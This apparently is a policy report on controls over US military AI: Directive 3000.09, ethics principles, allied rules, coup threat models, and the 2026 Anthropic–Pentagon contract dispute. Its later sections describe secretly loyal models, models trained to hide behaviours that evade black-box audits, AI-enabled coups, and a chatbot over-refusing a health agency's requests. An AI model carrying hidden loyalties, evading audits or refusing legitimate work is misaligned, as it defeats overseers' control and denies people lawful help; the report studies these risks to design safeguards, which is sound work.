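An autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, they check that the design leaves room for human judgment and limits failures, and that the programme has a testing plan. In the second, they check the test results, training, controls and legal review. A substantially changed version of an approved weapon must go through both reviews again.

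| Provision | 2012 version | 2023 version | Whom it restrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Offices that develop weapons |
| Review before fielding | The same three officials | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Offices that field weapons |
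| Exemption for defensive weapons | Supervised weapons that protect crewed bases and vehicles and do not select people as targets | Supervised weapons that protect crewed bases and vehicles, or deployed drones, and attack only materiel | Commanders, who may not use the weapons more widely without approval |
| Control by outsiders | Design must limit "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | Design must suit the consequences of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" | Designers and testers |
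| Waiver | Deputy Secretary may waive the reviews, but not the legal review | Deputy Secretary may waive the reviews, with no stated exception | Nobody, apart from requiring the Deputy Secretary's consent |

Both versions also exempt semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against materiel. The 2012 version required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be designed not to choose targets by themselves if they lost contact with the operator. The 2023 version omits this requirement, although a weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would no longer fit the definition of semi-autonomous.

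The directive's reviews require three senior officials to all approve a weapon before it is fielded. There is no similar rule for using it, so a single officer could send a drone fleet into action once the three have approved it for service. The President can also replace the civilian reviewers and move the Vice Chairman out of the post.

The directive allows a waiver for "urgent military need" but does not define the term. The 2012 text let the two under secretaries "and" the Chairman request one, which could mean that all three had to ask. The 2023 version lists four officials with "or" between them, so one official can now request a waiver and another can grant it, setting aside both reviews. The 2023 version also dropped the exception that kept the legal review from being waived, but this probably matters less because a separate clause still requires the services to carry out legal reviews.

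### Testing, updates and reprogramming

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must undergo realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, whether or not they need senior approval. Cyber tests must check that the weapon can survive attacks on its software. These requirements constrain the services and their contractors, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sets the standards for operational testing.

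Testing continues after a weapon passes its first operational tests. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required a regression test, which checks whether a software change has broken something that used to work. The 2023 version is more flexible, requiring appropriate testing of later changes, as directed by DOT&E, to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests.

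These rules would catch an update that made a drone misidentify ambulances. They would be less likely to catch one that let a single officer issue orders that used to need two officers' approval, unless the programme office had listed the second approval as a critical safety feature. A buyer who wanted to guard against control by a single official could start by adding the second approval to that list.

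Before fielding, the reviewers must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, but fast reprogramming is also a way to control the weapon, and the directive does not set how many people must approve a change. A programme could meet the requirement by showing that one engineer can change the behaviour of the whole fleet in an hour.

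### How far the directive restrains an authorised official

Most of the directive guards against malfunctions, careless or confused operators, and outsiders who interfere with the weapon. It offers much less protection against an official who has proper authority and wants to misuse it. The 2023 glossary defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend" to target, including excessive harm to bystanders. If a general intends to attack a parliament building and the drones hit it accurately, the attack is neither an unintended engagement nor a failure, which the directive defines as a loss of intended function.

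"Unauthorized parties" could cover some insiders. A systems administrator who used a valid password to load unapproved software would be acting without authority. But neither version defines the phrase. The glossary's open-ended list of causes of failure includes enemy cyber-attacks and infiltration of the supply chain, but not abuse by the military's own staff. A contractor could reasonably design against hackers and foreign agents and leave the administrator's access unchanged.

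Some of the wording restrains authorised officials. People who "authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" these weapons must follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are the military's orders on when to use force. This covers generals and senior Pentagon civilians as well as operators. But the duty falls on the person giving the order, and the weapon need not include anything to stop someone who ignores it. The rules of engagement also come from the same chain of command that orders the weapon's use.

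Lawyers must review each planned purchase or modification for consistency with "all applicable domestic and international law". Under this clause, a reviewer could cite the Posse Comitatus Act to object to a system for controlling American crowds. However, lawyers would review a general-purpose drone years before anyone unlawfully ordered its use against a crowd.

The clause on combatant commanders is the strongest evidence that the directive restricts senior officers as well as machines, operators and outsiders. Commanders must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon to operate outside the exempt categories without specific approval. A four-star officer with a fleet of semi-autonomous drones may not let them select their own targets without that approval, even if the software allows it. This could matter in a coup, because a plotter would have good reason to remove operators who might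 refuse to select a target.

The directive limits what some authorised officers may do, mainly by stopping them from making their weapons more autonomous. It does not require an officer to get anyone else's agreement before using a weapon in the way the reviewers approved. The Secretary of Defense, who can rewrite the directive, has even more freedom.

### The AI ethical principles and their present standing

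In February 2020, Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for the Pentagon's AI. Staff must use AI responsibly and minimise unintended bias. AI must be reliable within defined uses and traceable, meaning that staff understand how it works and can audit it. It must also be governable, which includes "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

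The governable principle is the most relevant to seizures of control, because an off switch in the right hands could stop a commandeered drone fleet. But the principle does not specify who must hold the switch, so a fleet that only its commander could turn off would comply. It also refers to "unintended behavior," which excludes harm that the commander intends. A buyer could make the principle much more useful by requiring that an office outside the commander's control also be able to deactivate the fleet. That office would need protection against the enemy and its own insiders, who could use it to disable the fleet.

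The 2023 directive requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the principles, which makes them part of binding Pentagon policy for these weapons. The principles have weaker standing elsewhere. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme for putting the principles into practice. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

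The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials working on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Most teams had taken at least first steps towards following the Pentagon's six Responsible AI tenets from 2021, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets were set out in a memo rather than a department instruction.

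The principles remain in force, but the office that helps staff follow them had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, and GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and clarify responsibilities but had not carried them out by 22 October. Hegseth had said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

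### British rules and allied promises

Britain's equivalent is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It covers AI across the ministry, so it can apply to the planning and intelligence software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, JSP 936 calls for "appropriate human oversight", and the wider British policy refers to "meaningful human control". One authorised official could satisfy either "control" or the American "judgment", though "control" sounds stricter.

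NATO's 2021 principles for military AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. A drone manufacturer has no legal duty to follow these principles, but it must deliver what its contract specifies. This is a strong argument for using procurement to make allied promises on military AI binding. A ministry can refuse to accept or pay for a system that fails a contractual test, and allies that buy from the same company could ask for the same test.

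A promise of "appropriate judgment" works only if somebody turns it into a requirement that an inspector can check. The phrase is too vague for a contract, and governments that agreed on it might disagree about what it requires. A small country may also have little influence over a large foreign supplier. Directive 3000.09 leaves foreign sales of autonomous weapons to the existing rules on technology security and disclosure, so it gives such a country no extra help. In contrast, the Air Force's nuclear rules require an ally's systems to meet American certification criteria before that ally may use American weapons.

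### What Congress has asked to know

Congress has used the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) to request information about the directive. The fiscal 2024 NDAA requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The fiscal 2025 act also requires regular reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires notice of waivers granted under the directive.

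These duties restrain the Secretary slightly, since a waiver is harder to defend when hostile members of Congress know about it. Without them, outsiders would have little chance of learning that a waiver existed. But Congress has no vote on the waiver, and the Pentagon does not need to report an order that sends an approved weapon on an unlawful mission. In 2026 a Senate committee went further and approved new rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

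### The overdue rewrite

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, or by about 3 September. One stated aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth asking how the Pentagon would manage the risks if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' judgment. Just Security's July article favoured clearer definitions over a complete overhaul.

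The 2023 version appears to have still been the latest public text in early December 2026, three months after the deadline for a new one. The Pentagon may still be writing the new version, or may have finished it without publishing it. The fiscal 2024 law requires officials to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive, even one that is not public. Nobody outside the government can say whether the reviews, the waiver or the limits on commanders will survive.

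The Pentagon is changing who will command these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters by October 2027. The officials in charge intend to talk to Congress about acquisition powers for the command. They wrote that if Congress does not pass legislation, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

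Under the 2023 directive, the services and Special Operations Command develop autonomous weapons and submit them for review, and the combatant commanders use them as approved. The new command could do both, as Special Operations Command already does on a smaller scale. A single headquarters might well be better at spotting incompatible or badly tested drones. But fewer people outside it would be involved in buying and operating weapons, and the three senior reviewers would have no say over the commander's orders once a weapon was in service.

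## The 2025 argument that automated forces could serve one person

Directive 3000.09 mostly guards against weapons that malfunction and outsiders who interfere with them. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about people who already have authority: heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. They argue that such a person could one day use AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy, with almost no human help. They see procurement as one of the defences.

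The argument concerns AI far more capable than anything available in 2025. It would outperform top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and could control robots that fully replace soldiers. An AI system that does exactly what one person wants would be enough, so the argument does not depend on AI escaping human control.

### Coups without soldiers

Today nobody can seize a country alone, because even a dictator needs people to fight, govern and keep the economy running. Davidson and colleagues think mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A general who wants to overthrow the government has to sound out other officers, and any of them could report him.

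Automated forces could remove that obstacle. In one of the report's scenarios, a military buys robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival power rises. The head of state insists that the robots obey him, since he is the commander in chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. The robots would therefore carry out his illegal orders in some circumstances.

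The scenario is believable because nobody needs to be planning a coup when the military signs the contract. A president could ask the supplier for the same feature whether the aim was to have dependable forces in a war or to stay in office illegally.

A coup would not require a fully automated military, because small forces have carried out coups before. Davidson and colleagues take three examples from a 2020 book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin. In Gabon, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba in February 1964 (the report gives the year as 1963), though French troops restored him within days. In Dahomey, now Benin, 60 troops deposed President Christophe Soglo in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

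These cases show that a small force can carry out a coup if no one else intervenes. Other troops may hold back because they fear bloodshed, think the coup is popular, or don't understand what is happening until it is too late. None of the three countries was a mature democracy, and a plotter in Washington with 150 armed drones would face a military of more than a million people. But if much of that military were automated, the plotter might be able to switch off the units that could have intervened. The size of past coup forces therefore can't be used to set a safe limit on how many drones one person may command.

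### Four routes through military AI

The report describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and purchasing rules would reach some much better than others.

In the robot scenario, the command structure is flawed because the machines give too much weight to one person's orders. Purchasing rules are most likely to help in this scenario, because the buyer decides who can give the system orders, the specification can list the approvals an order needs, and testers can check whether the system accepts orders without those approvals. The main weakness is that the people whose power the specification would limit run the organisation that writes it.

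A secret loyalty is hidden behaviour, built into an AI system, that serves one person or group against the system's official purpose. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to create one. Once AI does most of the company's research, the executive could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and each generation could pass the loyalty on. Military audits might come years too late to catch the original tampering. An honest drone manufacturer could also use one of these models to write its software and unknowingly deliver a hidden flaw. Purchasing rules could help by requiring records of how the supplier built the system and which AI tools it used, but they would have to cover subcontractors and the companies that make those tools.

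Hacking could let someone take over systems whose command structure is sound. A small group with exclusive access to the best hacking AI might find weaknesses in many military systems at once, disable some of those systems and use the rest. This would be easier if suppliers had reused the same software across the force. A buyer can demand independent security tests and different software in different systems, but cannot control who has a better hacking tool. The report recommends using powerful AI to find and repair weaknesses in military systems before deploying them widely, with several people watching so that nobody hides a weakness to exploit later.

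Someone could rapidly and secretly build up an automated force even if the military had deployed no AI. A head of state or senior officer could abuse procurement to equip a personal guard. Davidson and colleagues cite the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology quickly, as an example of purchasing with less oversight. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring reports on purchases of armed autonomous systems, including those made under other transaction (OT) agreements. But a company with automated factories could also switch from making general-purpose robots to making weapons for its own chief executive. Purchasing rules would not apply because the government would buy nothing. Only inspecting or licensing the factories could help, and their report recommends basing that oversight on what a factory could make, whatever its stated purpose.

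The possibility of a secret build-up also weakens Hamilton's argument that elections would expose a dangerous army while it was still growing. Automated factories might produce such an army between two elections.

### Dividing control and suppliers

Davidson and colleagues call their proposed rules preliminary and admit significant uncertainty about which would work best. Their central rule for armed forces is that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They suggest two ways to achieve this.

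One way to keep an automated force from serving one person is to retain the existing hierarchy and put each small group of autonomous weapons under a different junior officer. A general who wanted to use a large force would still need many subordinates to cooperate. This preserves more of the old check against a plot than the second option, but gives up some of the speed and staff savings that make automation attractive. The second option is to let a large group of weapons act together but require several people to approve its orders, with more approvers for bigger changes in its objectives and perhaps a court that could veto unlawful orders. This costs less, but a President might be able to choose all the approvers.

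The report also recommends buying autonomous weapons from several suppliers, so that no single company could subvert enough of them for a coup. Those suppliers would need to use AI from different developers. Otherwise, drones from five manufacturers could all have the same secret loyalty because they relied on one company's model.

This rule is useful against secret loyalties and shared software flaws, but it does nothing about a President whose orders every supplier's drones openly obey. The claim that a small force can be enough also weakens the case for the rule. If one of four suppliers were compromised, a quarter of the fleet could turn on the government, and the rule would help only if the other three quarters could fight back in time. Adding suppliers would also create more places to insert a secret loyalty, though each would control less of the fleet. Independent suppliers may become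 harder to find, since the report predicts that rising costs will reduce the number of leading AI developers.

Several smaller proposals could also go into a specification:

- Autonomous weapons would have a remote off switch, controlled by people, that does not depend on the AI model's own judgement.
- Fully autonomous weapons could operate only abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems. Human soldiers would deal with any domestic uprising.
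- Several independent teams would test the weapons in a very wide range of scenarios before deployment, looking for cases where the AI would assist a coup.

The second proposal would be fairly easy to write into a contract because it depends mainly on where the weapon is and whom it is used against. But under it, a government attacked by armed rebels could not use some of its best weapons.

### Can auditors find a secret loyalty?

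The evidence on detection comes from experiments in which researchers give a language model a hidden trait. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. According to Davidson and colleagues, a team that could only question the model failed, while teams with access to its training data succeeded. The objective concerned exploiting flaws in how training rewarded the model, so the experiment did not test whether teams could detect loyalty to a person.

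In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of traits. They made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One of the behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which used another AI model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%.

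The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, and a stronger model would probably find more. But Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrowly trained behaviours like the ones they studied may be easier to find than traits that developed more diffusely. Their scoring was also more lenient than a real purchase would allow. It counted a success if any of the ten guesses was right, but an official deciding whether to reject a model would need to know which guess was right.

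*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that fixed black-box tests never exposed a narrow secret loyalty in small models when auditors did not know whom it served. When auditors knew whom it served but not what triggered the behaviour, no test exposed it more than 17% of the time. Checking the training data worked better.

A buyer who can only question the finished product is therefore poorly placed to audit it. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to have access to the training data, the model's internal workings, the training code and the history of changes to that code. Companies treat much of this as a trade secret, so the military would probably have to negotiate for access before signing a contract.

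They also suggest measures to make a secret loyalty harder to insert. A developer could give different teams control of different stages of training and require several people to review the code. It could also take a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. The military could then check that the model on its drones is the one the auditors examined. Nuclear certification has a similar gap between the approved design and the delivered part, and fingerprints would be an inexpensive way to close it for software. But the fingerprint would still match if the auditors had missed a secret loyalty, because it proves only that nobody has changed the model since the audit.

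### Agents that refuse illegal orders

Another proposal is to build a soldier's duty to refuse illegal orders into the AI itself. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in government should serve the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. An AI agent here is a system that can do computer-based work as well as a human expert. They contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for their boss.

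One example in the 2025 argument is an automated version of the SEAL Team 6 case that Ghiotto examined. A future President who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI hacking agents to kill her opponent. Human officers might recognise the order as a crime, and they would risk prison if they took part. The threat of prison would not deter AI agents loyal to the President, and their only reason to refuse would be the risk of her getting caught.

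Punishment after the fact is a weak deterrent in this setting, because legal immunities protect the government and many of its officials from lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore favour requiring an agent to reach a minimum score on a test of how well it follows the law before the government could use it in a high-stakes role. This would be a form of certification, but somebody would first have to develop a good enough test.

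The 2025 proposal for law-following AI does not require agents to follow every law perfectly. It gives priority to the core of criminal and constitutional law, and leaves open which other laws to include and how much legal risk an agent may take. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

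O'Keefe and colleagues also concede that current training methods give no strong guarantee that an advanced agent will follow the law. An agent could behave well during testing but differently once deployed, particularly if someone had given it a secret loyalty.

### Does refusal weaken civilian control?

Civilian control allows elected leaders to make military decisions that officers dislike. An AI system that can refuse orders gives whoever trained it some of that power. Suppose a President orders a lawful strike and the drones refuse because they wrongly classify it as illegal. When a human pilot refuses, a commander can ask another pilot, but copies of one AI model are likely to make the same judgement, so one legal mistake could ground a whole fleet. An enemy could try to cause such a mistake by feeding the drones false information, such as that a missile battery is a hospital. A disloyal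 general who controlled software updates could also train the fleet to ignore the President and claim that this was respect for the law.

The best reply is that civilian control in the United States already operates through law. Congress shares authority over the armed forces, and soldiers must refuse clearly illegal orders. If Congress has made an act a crime, a drone designed to reject orders to commit it is following a decision by elected civilians. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly prefer law to a company's own ethical values because elected legislatures make laws and courts settle disputes about them. The limits that AI companies place on military use, disputed in 2026, are more open to the complaint that nobody elected the people who wrote them.

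This reply works well for a flagrant crime such as killing an election opponent. It is much weaker when the President and Congress disagree about what the law allows, because the developers' training would then decide which of them the fleet obeyed. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion from *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, that military AI could stay out of a real constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. That would keep the AI from deciding the outcome only if enough human soldiers remained to deal with the crisis. If a general had his own troops and the government relied on drones, a neutral fleet would in effect help the general.

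The objection is weaker against dividing control among people. If an order needs a second official's approval, the judgement stays with someone whom civilian leaders can appoint and courts can punish. A sensible buyer might rely mainly on human approval and require the AI to refuse only a short list of acts that are illegal in almost any circumstances.

### When nobody is sure what the law requires

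A President who uses troops unlawfully will probably have a legal opinion to justify it, and AI could make this problem worse. Davidson and colleagues point out that a leader with access to powerful AI advisers could search for the legal argument that best persuades the military's AI. An AI system might accept a loophole that a human officer would dismiss as absurd, and it would often know less about recent events than the officer.

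The 2025 paper considers three ways for an AI system to handle disputed cases and finds problems with all of them. The system could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but that person would then have too much power. It could defer to a committee or a court, but a committee that machines always obeyed could stage a coup itself. Or it could decide for itself which reading of the rules is reasonable, but it might then accept one that exploits a loophole. The paper's most confident recommendation is to test strange and controversial cases extensively in advance.

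O'Keefe and colleagues are more optimistic, because the law has established ways to resolve disagreements and a capable agent could consult lawyers in hard cases. This would help with an operation planned over several weeks, but it would do little for an order to surround a legislature within the hour, because no court could settle the dispute in time. When the law is disputed and the effects of force would be hard to undo, the safer default for an operation at home is probably to wait for another person's approval, though the same delay could get people killed during an attack abroad.

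Reviewing the system's records afterwards would not solve the problem either. A review can expose someone who needs many improper answers from an AI system, but a plotter in command of weapons might need only one.

### Could a leader remove the safeguards first?

A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup might also be able to have the safeguards removed first. Davidson and colleagues accept this risk but think safeguards would still help. They argue that governments cannot change the terms of an AI contract on their own, that other powerful people would resist some of the changes, and that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance.

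The point about contracts is too optimistic when applied to the US military. The government can terminate an ordinary FAR contract for convenience and buy from a company that asks for fewer limits. If the safeguard rests on a presidential order, a president can revoke it in a day, as happened with the equal-opportunity clause in January 2025.

The point about opportunists is stronger, because removing a safeguard takes time and may require engineers, lawyers and contracting officers to cooperate. The leader would have to reveal part of the plan while others could still object. The delay is most useful if someone outside the executive branch learns of the change before it takes effect. A safeguard that one administrator can quietly switch off would give almost no warning.

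### Is full automation too far off to matter?

Many people doubt that machines will replace soldiers soon. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years, while acknowledging broad disagreement. They cited a 2023 survey whose median estimates ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition, though that survey is now badly out of date. A robot soldier would also have to move, carry and repair things, and O'Keefe and colleagues noted in 2025 that robotics was widely thought to be advancing much more slowly than computer-based AI.

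Even partial automation could be dangerous. For some time, armed drones will need people to refuel, repair and rearm them, and those people could refuse to help a plotter. But their refusal would take effect only when the drones ran out of fuel or ammunition, and a coup can succeed or fail in a day. Purchasing rules also take years to write, and the military may keep using systems it bought under the old rules.

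In one of the report's scenarios, most officers have come to rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few senior officials hack it and make it tell everyone that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded, so nobody resists. Coups have often succeeded because they looked inevitable. The scenario involves no autonomous weapons, so a purchasing rule that applied only to them, as Directive 3000.09 largely does, would not cover the software that made the coup possible.

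## The 2026 dispute over contract limits on military AI

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether a supplier may limit what the military does with its AI. The dispute led to a presidential ban, two lawsuits and a new national security memorandum. Both sides argued about how to divide power between a company and the government, and paid little attention to how to divide it among government officials.

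### The prototype agreements and Anthropic's two limits

Alongside its July 2025 prototype agreement with Anthropic, the Pentagon signed similar ones with Google, OpenAI and xAI, each also worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records, many heavily redacted, that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

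Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

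In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Such a term, also called "any lawful use", lets the government use an AI system for anything the law allows, even if the vendor's policies prohibit it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

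Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained his objections in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He objected to mass surveillance partly because legislators had not written the law with AI in mind. An agency can buy phone location data, as the Defense Intelligence Agency did, and a capable model could combine such records into profiles of millions of people. Each step might be legal even if Congress would never have approved the result.

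### The ultimatum

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Tillipman points out that Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". That wording is broad enough to cover refusals and filters built into a model as well as contract terms.

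Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's other suppliers. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to the military and as essential to it.

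Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

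Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here". The military was reportedly still using Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to propose targets in its campaign against Iran.

### OpenAI's agreement and its wording

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was "rushed". OpenAI published only parts of the text and did not say whether the deal was a FAR contract, an other transaction (OT) agreement or something else.

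The published terms of OpenAI's contract allow any lawful use and refer to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance, autonomous weapons and military involvement in law enforcement. The Pentagon's own policies are a weak limit because the Pentagon can change them. OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws and policies "as they exist today", which would matter when the Pentagon rewrites Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. But outsiders can't judge how well that protection works without seeing the full agreement.

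Altman announced amendments on 2 March after a backlash from customers and from employees at OpenAI and Google. The main amendment begins "Consistent with applicable laws", lists the Fourth Amendment and two surveillance statutes, and states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans.

The opening phrase could give the legal background to a ban that stands on its own, or it could limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. If Pentagon lawyers decided that officials may lawfully buy location data and have the model profile every resident of a city, the contract would forbid this only on the first reading. Tillipman thinks the second reading fits the rest of the published terms better, because they leave the government to interpret the law.

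The word "intentionally" narrows the ban further. If analysts ask the model to trace a foreign agent's contacts and it compiles files on 500 Americans, officials could say they did not mean to watch Americans. A qualifier like this is reasonable, since almost any foreign intelligence work picks up some information about Americans by accident. But the published terms do not define domestic surveillance. A definition that covered foreseeable by-products, or a procedure for handling them, would leave much less room for dispute.

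OpenAI also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the services without a new agreement. This limit is easier to check than the surveillance ban because it depends on who uses the system rather than why they use it.

Less is known about the other companies. The Pentagon also sought to extend its 2025 agreements with Google and xAI to classified networks. By September 2026, OpenAI's was the only contract for classified use that the Pentagon had released to The Intercept, so outsiders could not compare the terms. Hegseth's memo required "any lawful use" language in all of these contracts.

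### What a company can do about a breach

A company that discovers the Pentagon breaking such a limit has few good options. Under an ordinary FAR contract, the Contract Disputes Act of 1978 sets the procedure. The company submits a claim to the contracting officer and can appeal if the officer rejects it. It must usually keep performing the contract until the dispute is decided, which may take months or years. The remedy is usually money paid to the company, which neither stops the misuse nor compensates the people under surveillance.

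The government can also terminate an ordinary contract for convenience, meaning without showing that the company did anything wrong. A company that complains therefore risks losing the work. A company that has negotiated its own right to terminate can use it only by withdrawing the technology, and by then the misuse has already happened. Even withdrawal might fail. The Washington Post reported that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to pull it before the military had a replacement.

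The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to OT agreements because they are not legally procurement contracts. The two sides may copy the Act's procedure into their agreement or write their own. A company could ask for an arbitrator who must rule within two days, and for the Pentagon to suspend the disputed use until then. But the company would need a lot of bargaining power to get such a clause, because the Pentagon can turn to a competitor.

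### Filters, refusals and the Intercept records

OpenAI's main answer to these problems is technical. It says it provides its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, controls access to them, and runs programs called classifiers that detect forbidden uses. Employees with security clearances also take part. Unlike a lawsuit, a filter can block a request before it causes any harm.

After Anthropic handed its models to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not see the requests, change the models or shut them down. A monitor in the military version of Claude recorded a risk score for each request, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores.

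It is unclear how far the Pentagon would tolerate OpenAI's filters if they blocked a use it considered lawful. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the military whatever it wanted.

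A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which works even after the developer loses access to the model. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found that the Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates" in a clause of an updated OpenAI contract, version P00003. A separate document shows that both sides signed an expanded P00003 on 6 February, three weeks before OpenAI announced its deal.

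OpenAI and the Pentagon say the released text was a draft. OpenAI says it rejected the clause and the Pentagon removed it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this version was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The records are good evidence that the Pentagon asked for the clause, but they do not establish that OpenAI agreed to it.

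The Pentagon had a legitimate reason to ask for a low refusal rate. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A similar refusal in combat could lead to deaths. But a low overall refusal rate is a crude target, because it counts a refusal to plan a lawful strike the same as a refusal to help kill an election candidate. A better specification would test the two separately, requiring few refusals of lawful military work and near-certain refusal of a short list of obvious crimes.

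### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. A federal court in San Francisco heard the challenge to the President's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252 of Title 10. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

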